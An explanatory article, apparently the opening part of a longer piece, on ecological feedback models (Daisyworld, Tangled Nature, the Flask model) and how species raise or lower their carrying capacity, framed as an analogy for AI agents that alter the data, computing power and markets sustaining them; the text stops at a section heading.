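# Gaia-style environmental feedback and AI agents that change their own resources

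## Background: how living things change the environment that limits them

Environmental feedback is a loop in which a population changes its surroundings and the change alters the population's later growth. For example, grazing animals thin the grass they will need next year, and earthworms loosen the soil in which their offspring will burrow. Evolutionary ecologists have built mathematical models of such loops. Some simulated populations raise the number of individuals that their environment can support, while others degrade their environment until they die out.

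Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now part of feedback loops that look broadly similar, in which a population of programs depends on something that its own activity alters. Developers train language models, programs that produce text, largely on writing from the public web. People then post the models' output on the web, where developers collect it for the next round of training. Running the models takes computing power, and the fees that customers pay help to buy more of it. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying, selling or programming with little supervision, work in markets and on software that people redesign in response.

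The ecological models may show how AI agents could enlarge or ruin the data, computing power and markets that sustain them. If so, the models give some idea of when a shared resource improves without anybody planning it, and when it collapses. But if programs differ from organisms in some way that matters, the resemblance is only a loose analogy and too weak to rely on.

### Growth up to a limit

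Most models of population growth start from the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in the nineteenth century:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of individuals, dN/dt is the rate at which that number changes, and r is the growth rate per individual when no resource is scarce. K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which growth stops because the population uses all of some limiting resource. The limiting resource is the one whose shortage sets the population size at the time. It may be food in one decade and nesting sites in the next.

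A deer herd with r = 0.5 per year and K = 1,000 grows by 0.5 × 100 × 0.9, or 45 deer a year, when it has 100 deer. Growth peaks at 125 deer a year when the herd reaches 500, then falls to 45 a year at 900 and zero at 1,000. At 1,200 deer, the bracket is negative and the herd shrinks by 120 a year.

Ecologists usually treat carrying capacity, K, as a fixed property of a place. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* explains why the image behind the term, a jug that holds a fixed amount of water, is misleading. Even in the logistic model, K depends on birth and death rates and on how crowding affects them, so a change in the animals can change K while the land stays the same. Some modellers also let the population itself raise or lower K. In *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009) added to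 K a term that depends on the population's past size.

### Three effects on a resource

A population's carrying capacity is the supply of the resource that limits it divided by the amount each member needs. If the deer's range grows 10,000 kg of edible plants a day and each deer needs 10 kg a day, the carrying capacity is 10,000/10 = 1,000 deer.

If the herd eats plants faster than they regrow, or tramples the ground so that less grows back, the supply drops to, say, 6,000 kg a day and K drops to 600. The standard case of a population that overshoots its carrying capacity and lowers it in the process, according to *Gompertz and Verhulst frameworks for growth and decay description* (2011), is deer or goats without natural enemies, which often overgraze their range and cause erosion. The outcome is worse in a closed space with a finite stock of food. Huzimura and Matsuyama, in *A Mathematical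 Model with Modified Logistic Approach for Singly-Peaked Population Processes*, made K depend on the amount of food left and fitted the resulting curve to historical records of deer herds. In their model, the population climbs, peaks and then declines toward extinction as the food runs out.

The herd can also use a fixed supply more efficiently. If each deer gets by on 8 kg, the same range supports 1,250. This gain is limited because each deer needs a minimum amount of food to survive. If that minimum is 5 kg, greater efficiency cannot raise the number above 2,000.

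Yeast experiments show how efficiency affects carrying capacity (K) under controlled conditions. Spor, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, grew twelve strains in three broths containing 0.25, 1 and 15 per cent glucose. Within each broth, every strain had the same supply, and the strains whose cells consumed glucose more slowly reached a higher K. Differences in consumption accounted for 37 to 70 per cent of the variation in K, depending on the broth. However, the slower-consuming strains had smaller cells, and in the two poorer broths they produced more cells but no greater total mass of yeast.

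Adding more of one resource increases a population only until another resource limits it. In the same experiment, the richest broth held at least fifteen times as much sugar as the others but supported only about three times as many cells. Part of the extra sugar went into larger cells, and something other than sugar had probably begun to limit the population.

In that experiment, the researchers added the sugar. It is rarer for a population to enlarge its own supply. If the deer could double the growth of their plants to 20,000 kg a day, K would rise to 2,000 at the old appetite. The maximum K, reached when each deer eats as little as possible, would rise from 2,000 to 4,000, and only a larger supply can raise it.

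Leaf-cutter ants come close to enlarging the resource that limits them. They carry cut leaves into their nests and use them to grow the fungus they eat. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, attribute the ants' colonies of millions of workers to this farming. One nest had about a thousand chambers, and the ants had dug out some 40 tonnes of soil. The ants still depend on leaves, however, and they strip citrus and eucalyptus plantations to get them. A resource may grow for one population and shrink for another, so any claim that it has grown has to specify for which population.

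These effects are easy to confuse because a population can grow under any of them. A herd that is depleting a finite food supply also grows for a while. Researchers have to measure the resource as well as the population to find out whether the population has raised its own limit.

Feedback is positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it opposes it. Ants that farm fungus create positive feedback, because more ants tend more fungus, which feeds more ants. When a deer herd grows, there is less grass for each deer, which slows the herd's growth, so the feedback is negative. The terms don't mean good or bad. Erosion that kills plants, whose loss causes more erosion, is also positive feedback. *Modeling structural change in spatial system dynamics* (Neuwirth, Peck and Simonovic, 2014) describes negative loops as stabilizing and positive ones as destabilizing, which is roughly right, but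 a positive loop can drive a boom as well as a collapse.

### The Gaia hypothesis and niche construction

The Gaia hypothesis extends the idea of environmental feedback to the whole planet. Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, started from two puzzles. Oxygen and methane react with each other, yet both persist in the air, some thirty orders of magnitude away from chemical equilibrium, because organisms keep replacing them. And the sun, on the figures they used, has brightened by at least 30 per cent since life began. They estimated that under the weaker early sun, an atmosphere of nitrogen and carbon dioxide much like the present one would have left the Earth at about −5 °C, but they read the geological record as showing that the oceans had never frozen. They proposed that living things collectively regulate the planet's chemistry and possibly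 its climate. The present hypothesis is that life and its environment form a system whose overall behaviour tends to keep conditions favourable to life, which is close to the definition in Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*. The 1974 version was stronger because it required a system that could sense a harmful trend and act against it. Evolutionary biologists objected that natural selection could not have produced such a system on a single planet. Defenders such as Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, now base their case on by-products like oxygen, which photosynthetic organisms give off as waste.

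Niche construction, a more modest idea, is the process by which organisms change the environment in which natural selection acts on them and their descendants. Hardly anyone disputes that it happens. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, set two conditions for it: an organism must significantly modify its surroundings, and the modification must alter the selection pressures on some organism, which may belong to another species. Showing that evolution has followed takes further evidence. The change need not benefit the organism that makes it. Snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside limestone, and in doing so turn roughly a tonne of rock per hectare into soil each year. The behaviour can also be learned rather than genetic. The article *Niche Construction* (1996) gives the example of British tits that learned to open the foil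 tops of milk bottles. The change matters for evolution when it lasts or recurs. Spiders keep rebuilding their webs, so every generation of spiders lives with webs. Earthworms leave their descendants an altered soil, a legacy that biologists call ecological inheritance. Biologists still disagree about whether any of this requires a revision of evolutionary theory.

Unlike the Gaia hypothesis, niche construction does not predict that conditions will get better, because it includes destroying an environment as well as improving it. Critics of the Gaia hypothesis wanted to see how regulation could arise without a regulator.

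### Daisyworld

Lovelock invented Daisyworld to answer them. It is an imaginary planet whose only life is two kinds of daisy, black and white, and whose sun slowly brightens. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, published the equations. For each colour,

dα/dt = α(xβ − γ)

where α is the share of the planet that the colour covers, x is the share still bare, β is the growth rate and γ is the death rate, which they set at 0.3. This is logistic growth with ground as the limiting resource. The new element is that β depends on temperature:

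β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

Black and white daisies have the same growth curve, which peaks at 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. They differ only in albedo, the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects, which is 0.25 for black daisies and 0.75 for white ones. Bare ground has an albedo of 0.5. Dark surfaces absorb more light, so a black patch is warmer than the planet's average and a white patch is cooler. With the heat transfer Watson and Lovelock chose, a black patch is always 10 °C warmer than a white one.

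When both daisy populations are steady, growth balances death for each, so both must have the same growth rate. Because they share a growth curve but have different temperatures, they must lie equally far on either side of its peak. The black daisies are therefore at 27.5 °C and the white at 17.5 °C. Both grow at a rate of 0.918, and together they cover about 67 per cent of the ground.

If the sun brightens enough to warm everything by one degree, the black daisies reach 28.5 °C, further from their optimum, and their growth rate (0.288) falls below their death rate (0.3). The white daisies reach 18.5 °C, closer to the optimum, and spread because their growth rate (0.310) now exceeds the same death rate. As white daisies replace black ones, the planet reflects more light and cools until the patches are back at 27.5 and 17.5 °C. Neither kind of daisy has any information about the planet's temperature,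 and the equations contain no target for it.

The whole history of the planet runs as follows, with brightness measured against a standard value of 1.

- Under a faint sun the planet is too cold for any daisy. The first to get a foothold are black, because a black patch is 5 °C warmer than the bare ground around it. As they spread they warm the planet, and the warmth speeds their spread. This is positive feedback, and the black population shoots up.
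- Once the planet is warm enough, white daisies appear. Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), in *Daisyworld*, put the range in which both colours survive at brightnesses from 0.75 to 1.38. Across that range white steadily replaces black while the total cover stays constant. A lifeless planet would heat up from about 6 °C to about 52 °C. Daisyworld's average temperature actually falls, from about 26 °C to about 19 °C, because each colour's temperature stays put while the share of the cooler colour grows.
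- Eventually only white daisies remain, and they have no more ground to gain from black ones. Further warming kills some of them, which exposes darker ground, which warms the planet and kills more. The population collapses and the temperature jumps to that of a lifeless planet.
- If the sun then dims again, the daisies do not come back at the brightness at which they vanished. The bare planet is so hot that a few white daisies cannot get started until the brightness has fallen to about 1.2.

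So the same mechanism produces stability in the middle of the range and abrupt change at both ends. The collapse is hard to reverse, and the long steady period before it gives little warning because total cover stays the same throughout.

Changing the temperature does not raise the daisies' maximum cover. Daisies with the same albedo as bare ground, which have no effect on temperature, would cover 70 per cent of the planet at the ideal brightness, slightly more than the coloured daisies do. But they would die out once the brightness reached about 1.15. The coloured daisies keep the existing ground usable across a much wider range of solar brightness, which is a weaker effect than creating new ground.

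Watson and Lovelock also tried to break the regulation by putting bright clouds over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet as white ones did. The white daisies went extinct, and the black ones regulated the temperature alone. Regulation survived because growth peaks at an optimum temperature and falls on either side. Whichever way daisies push the temperature, they eventually reach a range where more daisies mean slower growth, and the push stops. A single colour can therefore hold the temperature steady, though away from the optimum. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) likens the two colours to a pair of reins that pull in opposite directions.

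The biologist W. Ford Doolittle remains unimpressed by Daisyworld, and wrote in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2024) that its regulation is "baked in". Arthur and Wilkinson quote this remark and reply that the model was a parable. Watson and Lovelock had themselves warned readers that they were describing a fictional world. In 1983 critics doubted that regulation could arise at all from organisms and environment acting on each other, and one worked example was enough to remove that doubt. Arthur and Wilkinson add that regulation emerges in runs of later models, which have evolving organisms and quite different rules, without anyone having written it into the equations.

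Both sides have a point, but they are arguing about different claims. Daisyworld shows that living things could regulate their environment, but it is weak evidence about any real system. The strongest reason comes from Wood and colleagues, whose review is sympathetic to the model. They point out that a daisy changes its own temperature and the planet's in the same direction. In a cold spell, the colour that helps the planet also helps the individual plant, so selection favours it automatically. They call this a special case that is uncommon in nature. Much of what follows about organisms and AI depends on whether changes that benefit the individual also benefit the shared environment.

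### Learned agents

Daisies have fixed traits, and the population adjusts only as some die and others replace them. AI systems can change in more ways. A learned agent is a program that acts towards goals and acquired its behaviour through training or simulated evolution rather than from hand-written rules. Most learned agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights.

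Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to make it more likely to produce the right answer or earn a reward. Simulated evolution is closer to biology. The program copies networks, adds random mutations to their weights, and makes more copies of the networks that do well. A language model can also change its behaviour without any change to its weights, because it responds to its context, which is the text available to it while it works. This text may include instructions, documents, messages from other agents and a record of its own earlier steps. Such a change takes seconds and disappears with the context, unless somebody stores the text where a later agent will read it.

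These differences affect how a changed environment can reach later agents. A polluted web page may enter the training data of a model that does not exist yet. A depleted food patch in a simulation affects which networks survive to leave copies. A note in a shared file can alter the next agent's behaviour the same afternoon. Commercial models also differ from the daisies in that a company decides which models to copy and which to withdraw.

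We can compare cases as different as a herd of deer and a fleet of software agents by asking the same four questions about each. We first answer them for Daisyworld.

1. What resource limits the population? For the daisies it is fertile ground at a temperature they can tolerate.
2. How does the population alter that resource? Each daisy's colour warms or cools its own patch and, very slightly, the whole planet.
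3. How does the alteration return to later members of the population? It reaches them as the temperature in which they have to grow.
4. Do the kinds that improve the resource gain by it? On Daisyworld they do, since a black daisy on a cold planet warms its own patch more than anyone else's. A deer that ate less to spare the range would simply leave more grass for its neighbours.

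## The Tangled Nature model: species that raise or lower their own carrying capacity

In the Tangled Nature model, species alter each other's environment at random, for better or worse, and new species keep appearing by mutation. Unlike Daisyworld, the model has no built-in link between helping the planet and helping oneself. Christensen and colleagues (2002) built the original version, described in *Tangled Nature*, to study how species evolve in response to one another, with a fixed limit on crowding. Arthur and Nicholson (2017), in *An Entropic Model of Gaia*, let the species change that limit. Species in this model also help and harm one another directly, whereas in many other models of Gaia, such as the Flask model of microbes, they affect one another only through a shared environment.

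### The rules

Each individual's genome is a string of twenty 0s and 1s, and all individuals with the same genome form one species. About a million species (2²⁰) are possible, but only a few exist at any time.

Two tables of random numbers, J and M, set how the species affect one another. The entry J_ij is the direct effect of species j on the reproduction of species i, as when one eats the other. Three quarters of the entries in J are zero. The entry M_ij is the damage that species j does to the environment of species i, so a negative entry means an improvement. For example, photosynthetic organisms have little direct contact with carnivores but supply the oxygen that carnivores breathe. Each non-zero entry is the product of two draws from a bell curve centred on zero, multiplied by 100 for J and by 0.1 for M. Help and harm are therefore equally likely in both tables.

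The fitness of species i combines these effects with crowding:

f_i = Σ_j J_ij n_j − μN − Σ_j M_ij n_j N_j

N_j is the number of individuals of species j, N is the total population, and n_j = N_j/N is the species' share of it. The middle term represents crowding. Each individual, whatever its species, lowers everyone's fitness by μ = 0.1 through competition over an unspecified shared resource. The last term is the environmental effect, which grows as the species causing it becomes more numerous.

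An individual with fitness f reproduces with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is one half at f = 0 and approaches 0 or 1 at the extremes. The program repeats two steps:

1. Pick an individual at random and, with that probability, replace it with two copies. Each digit of each copy flips with probability 0.01.
2. Pick an individual at random and remove it with probability 0.2.

About 18 per cent of copies have at least one changed digit and so belong to a different species from their parent. A generation is N/0.2 repetitions, roughly the time the population takes to turn over. Ignoring mutation, a species' population stays steady when its chance of reproducing is also 0.2, which corresponds to a fitness of about −1.4. The population grows if fitness is higher than this and shrinks if it is lower.

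### Carrying capacity in the model

To find the carrying capacity, Arthur and Nicholson ignore mutation and treat the reproduction curve as a straight line near the balance point. With the constants absorbed into J, M and μ, each species then grows at the rate dN_i/dt = N_i f_i. Adding up all the species gives

dN/dt = Σ_i N_i Σ_j J_ij n_j − μN² − Σ_i N_i Σ_j M_ij n_j N_j

Because N_i = N n_i and N_j = N n_j, a factor of N comes out of the first term and a factor of N² out of the last. What remains of each depends only on which species are present and in what proportions:

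r = Σ_ij n_i J_ij n_j

E = −Σ_ij n_i M_ij n_j²

Here r is the average direct help that individuals get from one another. E is the habitability, the species' combined effect on carrying capacity, and it is positive if they raise it. The equation becomes

dN/dt = rN − (μ − E)N²

and growth stops at

K = r/(μ − E)

This is the logistic equation again, except that the species present now determine both the growth rate and the carrying capacity.

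Suppose r = 10 and μ = 0.1. With no environmental effects, K = 10/0.1 = 100. If the species improve one another's environment so that E = 0.02, K rises to 10/0.08 = 125. If they degrade it so that E = −0.02, K falls to 10/0.12, or about 83. But K would also reach 125 if E stayed at zero and r rose to 12.5, so population size alone does not show whether E or r has changed.

The formula breaks down if E reaches μ. Take two equally common species that have no direct interaction but improve each other's environment, so that both entries in M are −m. In this case E = m/4, which exceeds μ once m is greater than 4μ, or 0.4. The fitness of each is

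f = N̄(m/2 − 2μ)

where N̄ is the number of individuals in each species. With m = 0.5, fitness is 0.5 when each species has 10 members and 5 when each has 100. The more there are, the faster they multiply, and the population explodes.

No real resource could support this runaway growth. Arthur and Nicholson kept the environmental effects small enough that it happened in only about 1 per cent of runs, and they left those runs out of their statistics. This removed the cases of strongest improvement, so it cannot explain why average E was positive. In some other runs, a pair of species began to grow this way, but a mutant arose and stopped them. In *Selection Principles for Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2019) dealt with the problem more neatly by subtracting a further term, νN², from every species' fitness, with ν = 0.000005. The term hardly matters in a small population but equals the ordinary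 crowding term at 20,000 individuals. They also simplified the environmental term, which did not change the qualitative results.

### Quakes

A typical run consists of long stable periods separated by abrupt collapses or rearrangements of the dominant species, called quakes. In a stable period, a few abundant species that help one another make up most of the population. Modellers call these species the core, and include any species with at least 5 per cent as many members as the most abundant one. A cloud of rare mutants surrounds the core and makes up most of the species but few of the individuals. This division appears in run after run, although nobody programs it in.

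A quake starts when a mutant appears that can spread. Leaving environmental effects aside, the mutant, species a, needs

Σ_j J_aj n_j > μN − 1.4

To establish itself, a newcomer needs direct help from the residents of more than 98.6 in a population of 1,000, and more than 118.6 in a population of 1,200. Large values of J, the interaction strength, are exponentially rarer than small ones, so a bigger population keeps out far more newcomers. Becker and Sibani (2013) worked out this account of how quakes begin in *Evolution and non-equilibrium physics*, and also found that the model stops evolving if the range of possible fitness values has a limit. The long-run trends therefore depend on stronger interactions always being possible, however rare.

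The outcome depends on how the newcomer affects the core. In a parasitic quake, the newcomer lives off the core species while crowding them, and may also harm them directly. Their fitness drops below −1.4 and their numbers fall. Because the core species depend on one another, the whole core collapses, and the newcomer collapses with it. A new core then forms from the few survivors. In a symbiotic quake, the newcomer helps the existing core enough to make up for the extra crowding, and joins it.

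Evolutionary biologists had objected to the Gaia hypothesis that cheats, which benefit from a good environment without contributing to it, would take over and ruin it. This can happen in the model, often with catastrophic results, so the question is what happens over many collapses.

Total population gives no useful warning of a quake, just as total cover gave little warning on Daisyworld. According to Jensen's 2018 review, *Tangled Nature*, researchers could predict about 80 per cent of quakes a few generations ahead by calculating the direction in which the current community was least stable and watching for movement in that direction. The usual warning sign was a rare new type that suddenly began to multiply.

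### What rises and what does not

In the 2017 study, Arthur and Nicholson ran the model 1,000 times for 200,000 generations each and averaged the results. Population rose roughly with the logarithm of time, so it grew about as much between generations 10,000 and 100,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Quakes became rarer. E was positive on average, although the random entries in M were equally likely to be positive or negative.

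However, E did not keep rising. In the 2017 study, its average rose and then fell but stayed above zero. In the later study, it was "consistently positive, though apparently not increasing". The continued growth in population came mainly from r, because the species in successive cores helped one another more strongly. *Directionality measures in evolutionary ecological networks* (2025) gives a similar account of the original model, which has no environmental effects. In that model, communities last longer as their networks become more robust and, typically, more mutually helpful.

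In the published measurements of E, the species' net effect on the environment is good but stops improving, while their carrying capacity keeps rising for another reason. Summaries often conflate these two results. For example, *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2024) describes earlier work as showing that the species tend to increase the "abiotic carrying capacity", the part set by the non-living environment, over time, which the measurements do not support.

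### Why selection on environmental effects is weak

Arthur and Nicholson set every M_ii to zero, so a species' effect on the environment directly changes the fitness of other species but not its own. It can benefit from improving the environment only if the species it helps become more numerous and help it in return.

A new species is also too rare to have much effect on its environment. Its effect on a resident's environment is proportional to n_j N_j, which equals N_j²/N. If a mutant species has an entry of −0.1, a fairly typical size, then a single mutant in a community of 1,000 raises the resident's fitness by 0.1 × 1²/1,000, or 0.0001. When the species has 300 of the 1,000 individuals, the gain is 0.1 × 300²/1,000, or 9. But whether the mutant species grows from 1 individual to 300 depends mostly on the direct help it receives, which matters from the start.

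Some selection still occurs after a quake, when several groups of species are growing at once. A group that harms its own members' environment grows well at first but slows down as its numbers rise, which gives a competing group time to overtake it. Arthur and Nicholson traced one such case. Three species that helped one another began to form a core around generation 1,040, but together they made a poor environment for two of the three. A fourth species, rare until then, had a much higher net growth rate and soon dominated a new core that lasted. If the first group had improved its environment, it might have filled the available room before the fourth species could spread.

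Cores that damage their environment sometimes take over, but they support smaller populations, so the barrier to invaders is lower and they tend not to last as long. This is enough to keep average E above zero. As r increases over a run, a new core can grow large before its environmental effects have much influence, and selection on those effects weakens further.

### Luck, repetition and memory

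A system that is stable and populous late in a run may have improved, but there are also less interesting explanations. The later paper by Arthur and Nicholson includes an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

Doolittle's idea of selection by survival requires many separate systems. The fragile ones die out, so those that remain are more stable on average, even if none has improved. To isolate this effect, Arthur and Nicholson switched off mutation and started 1,000 runs, each with 500 individuals divided among a fixed number of species. Small populations died out through chance fluctuations. Average population, core diversity and E all rose among the surviving runs, only because the weak runs were no longer counted.

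Sequential selection needs only one system, which passes through a series of states and spends most of its time in the stable ones. To test it, Arthur and Nicholson again left mutation off, but whenever a run died out they restarted it with a new random set of species. Most poor sets died out within a few thousand generations, so by the end almost every run had a durable set, and average population again rose. But each restart was independent of the earlier ones, so past failures did not improve a run's chances on its next attempt.

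Arthur and Nicholson then switched mutation back on. Most runs now survived to the end, so the disappearance of weak runs could not explain the rise in average population. After each quake, the new core formed from species left over from the previous period, including remnants of the old core, the invader, the cloud and their close mutants. The restart experiment had shown that runs beginning with more species ended with larger and more stable populations. With mutation on, the cloud grew over time, so more species were available to form a new core after later quakes. They conclude that each new core tends to be better than the last, though any particular one may be worse.

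They call this an entropic hierarchy. The entropy of a state here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements that can produce it, and has nothing to do with heat. They compare the process to a particle bouncing around in a row of boxes, each larger than the last and joined by small holes. The particle soon escapes a small box but takes much longer to leave a large one, so it drifts toward the large boxes without any force pushing it. In plain sequential selection the boxes would be in random order, so the particle would still spend most of its time in large boxes but would not move steadily toward larger ones.

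*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023) reduces the three processes to dice games in which the number rolled is also the number of turns before the next roll.

- For selection by survival, roll a great many six-sided dice once and remove each when its turns run out. The average face showing is 3.5 at first and 5 by the fourth turn, when only fours, fives and sixes remain.
- For sequential selection, keep rolling one die. At a random moment the expected face is 4.33, which is higher than 3.5 because a six stays on the table six times as long as a one. It does not improve with time.
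- For the entropic hierarchy, start with a one-sided die and add a side whenever the highest face comes up. The expected face is about 12 after 1,000 turns and about 121 after a million.

The die improves only in the last game, where doing ten times as well takes a thousand times as long. Progress in the full model is even slower. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) shows that a larger pool of species brings only a modest benefit because the strength of the interactions within the best available group rises with the logarithm of the pool's size, so each doubling of the pool adds about the same amount.

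Arthur and Nicholson name three conditions for an entropic hierarchy: Darwinian selection, periodic resets, and a reservoir of diversity that survives the resets. In the model, the main reservoir is the cloud. For real life they suggest dormant microbes, refuges where species survive a bad climate, and gene exchange between microbes, which can preserve a useful gene after the species that evolved it has gone extinct. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* restates the requirements more generally as random variation, states that differ in how long they last, and enough memory that each state resembles the one before. Simple survival doesn't meet these requirements because it lacks continuing variation, nor does restarting from scratch, which lacks memory. The paper gives neural network training as another example, since each update keeps most of the previous weights and the changes become smaller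 near the optimum. But training preserves whatever scores well on its objective, which need not include behavior that maintains the resources the network relies on.

These conditions may not be sufficient. Jensen's review reports that adaptation stops if the mutation rate is too high, because a successful type loses its advantage before it can spread. When species also arrive from outside, a gradual random drift replaces the abrupt quakes. The increase in stability also disappeared when researchers replaced the curve that turns fitness into reproduction with straight segments. Jensen points out that any smooth curve running from 0 to 1 must bend somewhere, so this requirement may be easy to meet in nature. Still, these results weaken Arthur and Nicholson's argument that the model is very general because any system of interacting species looks like it near equilibrium. That resemblance is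 in the growth equations, and the long-run trend also depends on other details.

### Adding a temperature

*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023) replaces the table M with a single planetary temperature. Each species warms or cools the planet by a random amount, and warming and cooling are equally likely. Direct interactions are strongest at a temperature of 100 and half as strong at 98 or 102. All species share this optimum, so they cannot adapt to a different temperature.

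At a background temperature of 105, interactions would run at about 14 per cent of full strength if life had no effect. Over 100,000 generations, about 9 per cent of runs died out, compared with 3 per cent at a background of 100. The surviving runs had either a core that cooled the planet and could support a large population, or one that warmed it and kept a small population barely alive. The cooler group's share of the survivors grew over time, mostly because runs moved from hot states to cool ones through quakes. There were too few extinctions to explain most of the shift. A new core was as likely to warm the planet as to cool it, but the hot cores had small populations and soon gave way to invaders.

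Arthur and Nicholson then compared species that could affect the temperature with species that could not, at background temperatures from 80 to 120. About the same proportion of runs survived, so feedback did little to prevent total extinction. It did allow large populations when the background was far from the ideal temperature. At the ideal background, feedback reduced the population because some strongly cooperative cores also pushed the temperature away from the ideal.

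Runs ended cooler and more populous when the background rose from 100 to 110 over 100,000 generations than when it rose over 10,000. With the faster rise, average population stopped growing because conditions worsened more quickly than quakes could produce better cores. But the slower runs also had ten times as long to evolve, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Shocks from outside

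In the 2024 study, Arthur and colleagues let each run develop for 10,000 generations, then raised μ from 0.1 to 0.4 for another 10,000, which cut the carrying capacity to about a quarter. They then returned μ to 0.1 for 30,000 more generations. More runs died out than without the shock, but the survivors ended with populations about 5 per cent larger. Because populations grow logarithmically in the model, runs without the shock would need many thousands more generations to reach that size.

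The gain came from runs in which the shock set off a quake that would not otherwise have happened. Random fluctuations are larger relative to population size in small populations, and cutting a population to a quarter roughly doubles their relative size. A fluctuation can briefly weaken the core enough to let an invader in. Some of the resulting cores were better than the old ones. Many of the worse ones died out during the shock and were therefore not counted in the average, so the gain is partly due to selection by survival.

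The 5 per cent gain therefore applies only to runs that survive the shock. If extinct runs were counted as populations of zero, the shock would lower the overall average if it wiped out more than about one in twenty of the runs that would otherwise have survived. Splitting the population among four separate refuges, under a shock four times as severe, increased both the gain and the number of extinctions. The study also set environmental effects at a tenth of their 2017 strength, so it provides little evidence about whether shocks lead species to improve their surroundings.

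Arthur and colleagues show three runs with and without the shock. In one, the shock made no lasting difference, in another it wiped out all life, and in the third it changed the population's later course. The upward trends in these studies are averages over about a thousand histories, whereas Earth has had only one. The 2017 paper says explicitly that life does not necessarily improve the environment in any single history. A run can have fewer individuals after a quake, spend a long time with a core that degrades its surroundings, or die out before a better core appears.

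## Microbes that recycle their nutrients and microbes that poison themselves

The Tangled Nature model randomly sets whether one species improves another's surroundings, without specifying how. In *The Flask model* (Williams and Lenton, 2007), simulated microbes change their surroundings by eating some substances and excreting others. They live in a flask of liquid that receives a steady inflow of nutrients. The population starts out identical and then mutates, and the microbes mostly end up living off one another's waste. Biologists have since grown real bacteria whose waste changes the acidity of the liquid around them, and some of those populations wipe themselves out within a day.

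### How competition for food closes a loop

A simulated microbe's genome determines which nutrients it eats, which it excretes, how it changes conditions such as temperature or acidity, and which conditions suit it. No microbe can eat what it excretes. A microbe changes the temperature as a by-product of growth, so doing so uses no extra resources. Because the liquid is well mixed, a microbe that improves the temperature improves it equally for its competitors and, unlike a daisy, gains no advantage over them.

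Suppose a flask receives nutrient A, and the first microbes turn A into B. They multiply until they eat A as fast as it arrives, while B goes unused. A mutant that can eat B has that food supply to itself, so it spreads. If it happens to excrete A, the first kind of microbe has more to eat and produces more B, and both populations grow. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, by Lenton, Daines and colleagues, explains this as ordinary natural selection. A mutation that lets a microbe eat waste will spread if it helps the microbe reproduce more than it hinders it. The loop can therefore form without any microbe sacrificing its own reproduction for others, and once it has formed, each member's growth helps the others.

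If the community recovers a fraction ρ of the nutrients it uses, each unit gets used 1/(1 − ρ) times on average. If the inflow alone can feed 100 microbes, recovering half of the nutrients supports 200, recovering 80 per cent supports 500, and recovering 95 per cent would support 2,000. However, every use turns some energy into heat, which microbes cannot recycle. If there is only enough energy for 500 microbes, recycling more than 80 per cent of the nutrients does not support any more.

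The Flask model has a fixed external energy supply, which Lenton points out sets a carrying capacity that the microbes can reach but not raise. In the terms used for the deer, recycling increases the supply of one limiting resource until a different resource becomes the limit. A growing population in the Flask model is therefore using capacity that existed from the start, whereas the Tangled Nature model has no such fixed limit.

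### Rebels

Communities that recycle their nutrients are vulnerable to their members' side effects on the environment. Williams and Lenton call a mutant a "rebel" if it grows fast on a resource the others have barely touched and, in doing so, pushes the environment away from the conditions that suit most of the community. Lenton and colleagues compare this to humans tapping fossil fuels. The rebel need not benefit from the damage. Its neighbours eat less as conditions move away from their optimum, the population crashes, and the recycling loop breaks.

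The recycling loop usually re-forms after a crash. In one run that Lenton reproduces, the population recovered with much the same balance of eating habits as before, but it settled at a new environmental state, with microbes that preferred it. Chemistry allows only a few loops, so newcomers tend to take over the old roles. In the worst cases, the environment changed faster than the microbes could adapt, and they all died. Such extinctions became rarer as the runs went on. A community that has eaten almost all its nutrients leaves little for a rebel to grow on, much as a large population in the Tangled Nature model keeps out newcomers.

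How much side effects matter depends on how sensitive the microbes are to them. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Multiple states of environmental regulation in well-mixed model biospheres*, tested this in a single flask whose microbes could not adapt. All of them did best at a temperature of 150 on an arbitrary scale, while a flask without life settled at 100. The most a microbe could eat in one step was

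C = C_max e^(−(τ(T − 150))²)

where C_max is the most it could eat in ideal conditions, T is the temperature, and τ is the microbes' sensitivity to it. At τ = 0.01, a microbe in a flask at 100 can still eat at 78 per cent of the full rate. At τ = 0.03 it manages only 11 per cent. Nicholson and colleagues ran the model 100 times at each setting, for 100,000 steps. Every run survived at sensitivities up to 0.015. Half survived at 0.02, 18 per cent at 0.025, and 9 per cent at 0.03.

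At low sensitivity, food limits the population. The microbes eat everything that arrives, and the temperature wanders at random because it hardly affects them. It eventually reaches a level at which they can barely eat and settles there, much as a single colour of daisy can hold Daisyworld's temperature steady. If the microbes are warming the flask, the temperature hovers around the hottest level they can bear, because above that level they eat less and give off less heat, and the inflow then cools the flask. If a mutation doubles the average microbe's heat output, roughly half the microbes die, and the total heating stays about the same.

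This is regulation, and it needs no selection between rival flasks. But it works through hunger and keeps the population below the number the food could support. It also depends on conditions in the flask without life. At a sensitivity of 0.03, it did not restrain microbes that cooled the flask, because a lifeless flask was already too cold for them. In one such run, the temperature fell below 150, and a warming mutant appeared in time to reverse the fall. When the temperature fell again, no such mutant appeared and the population died out.

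### Many flasks joined together

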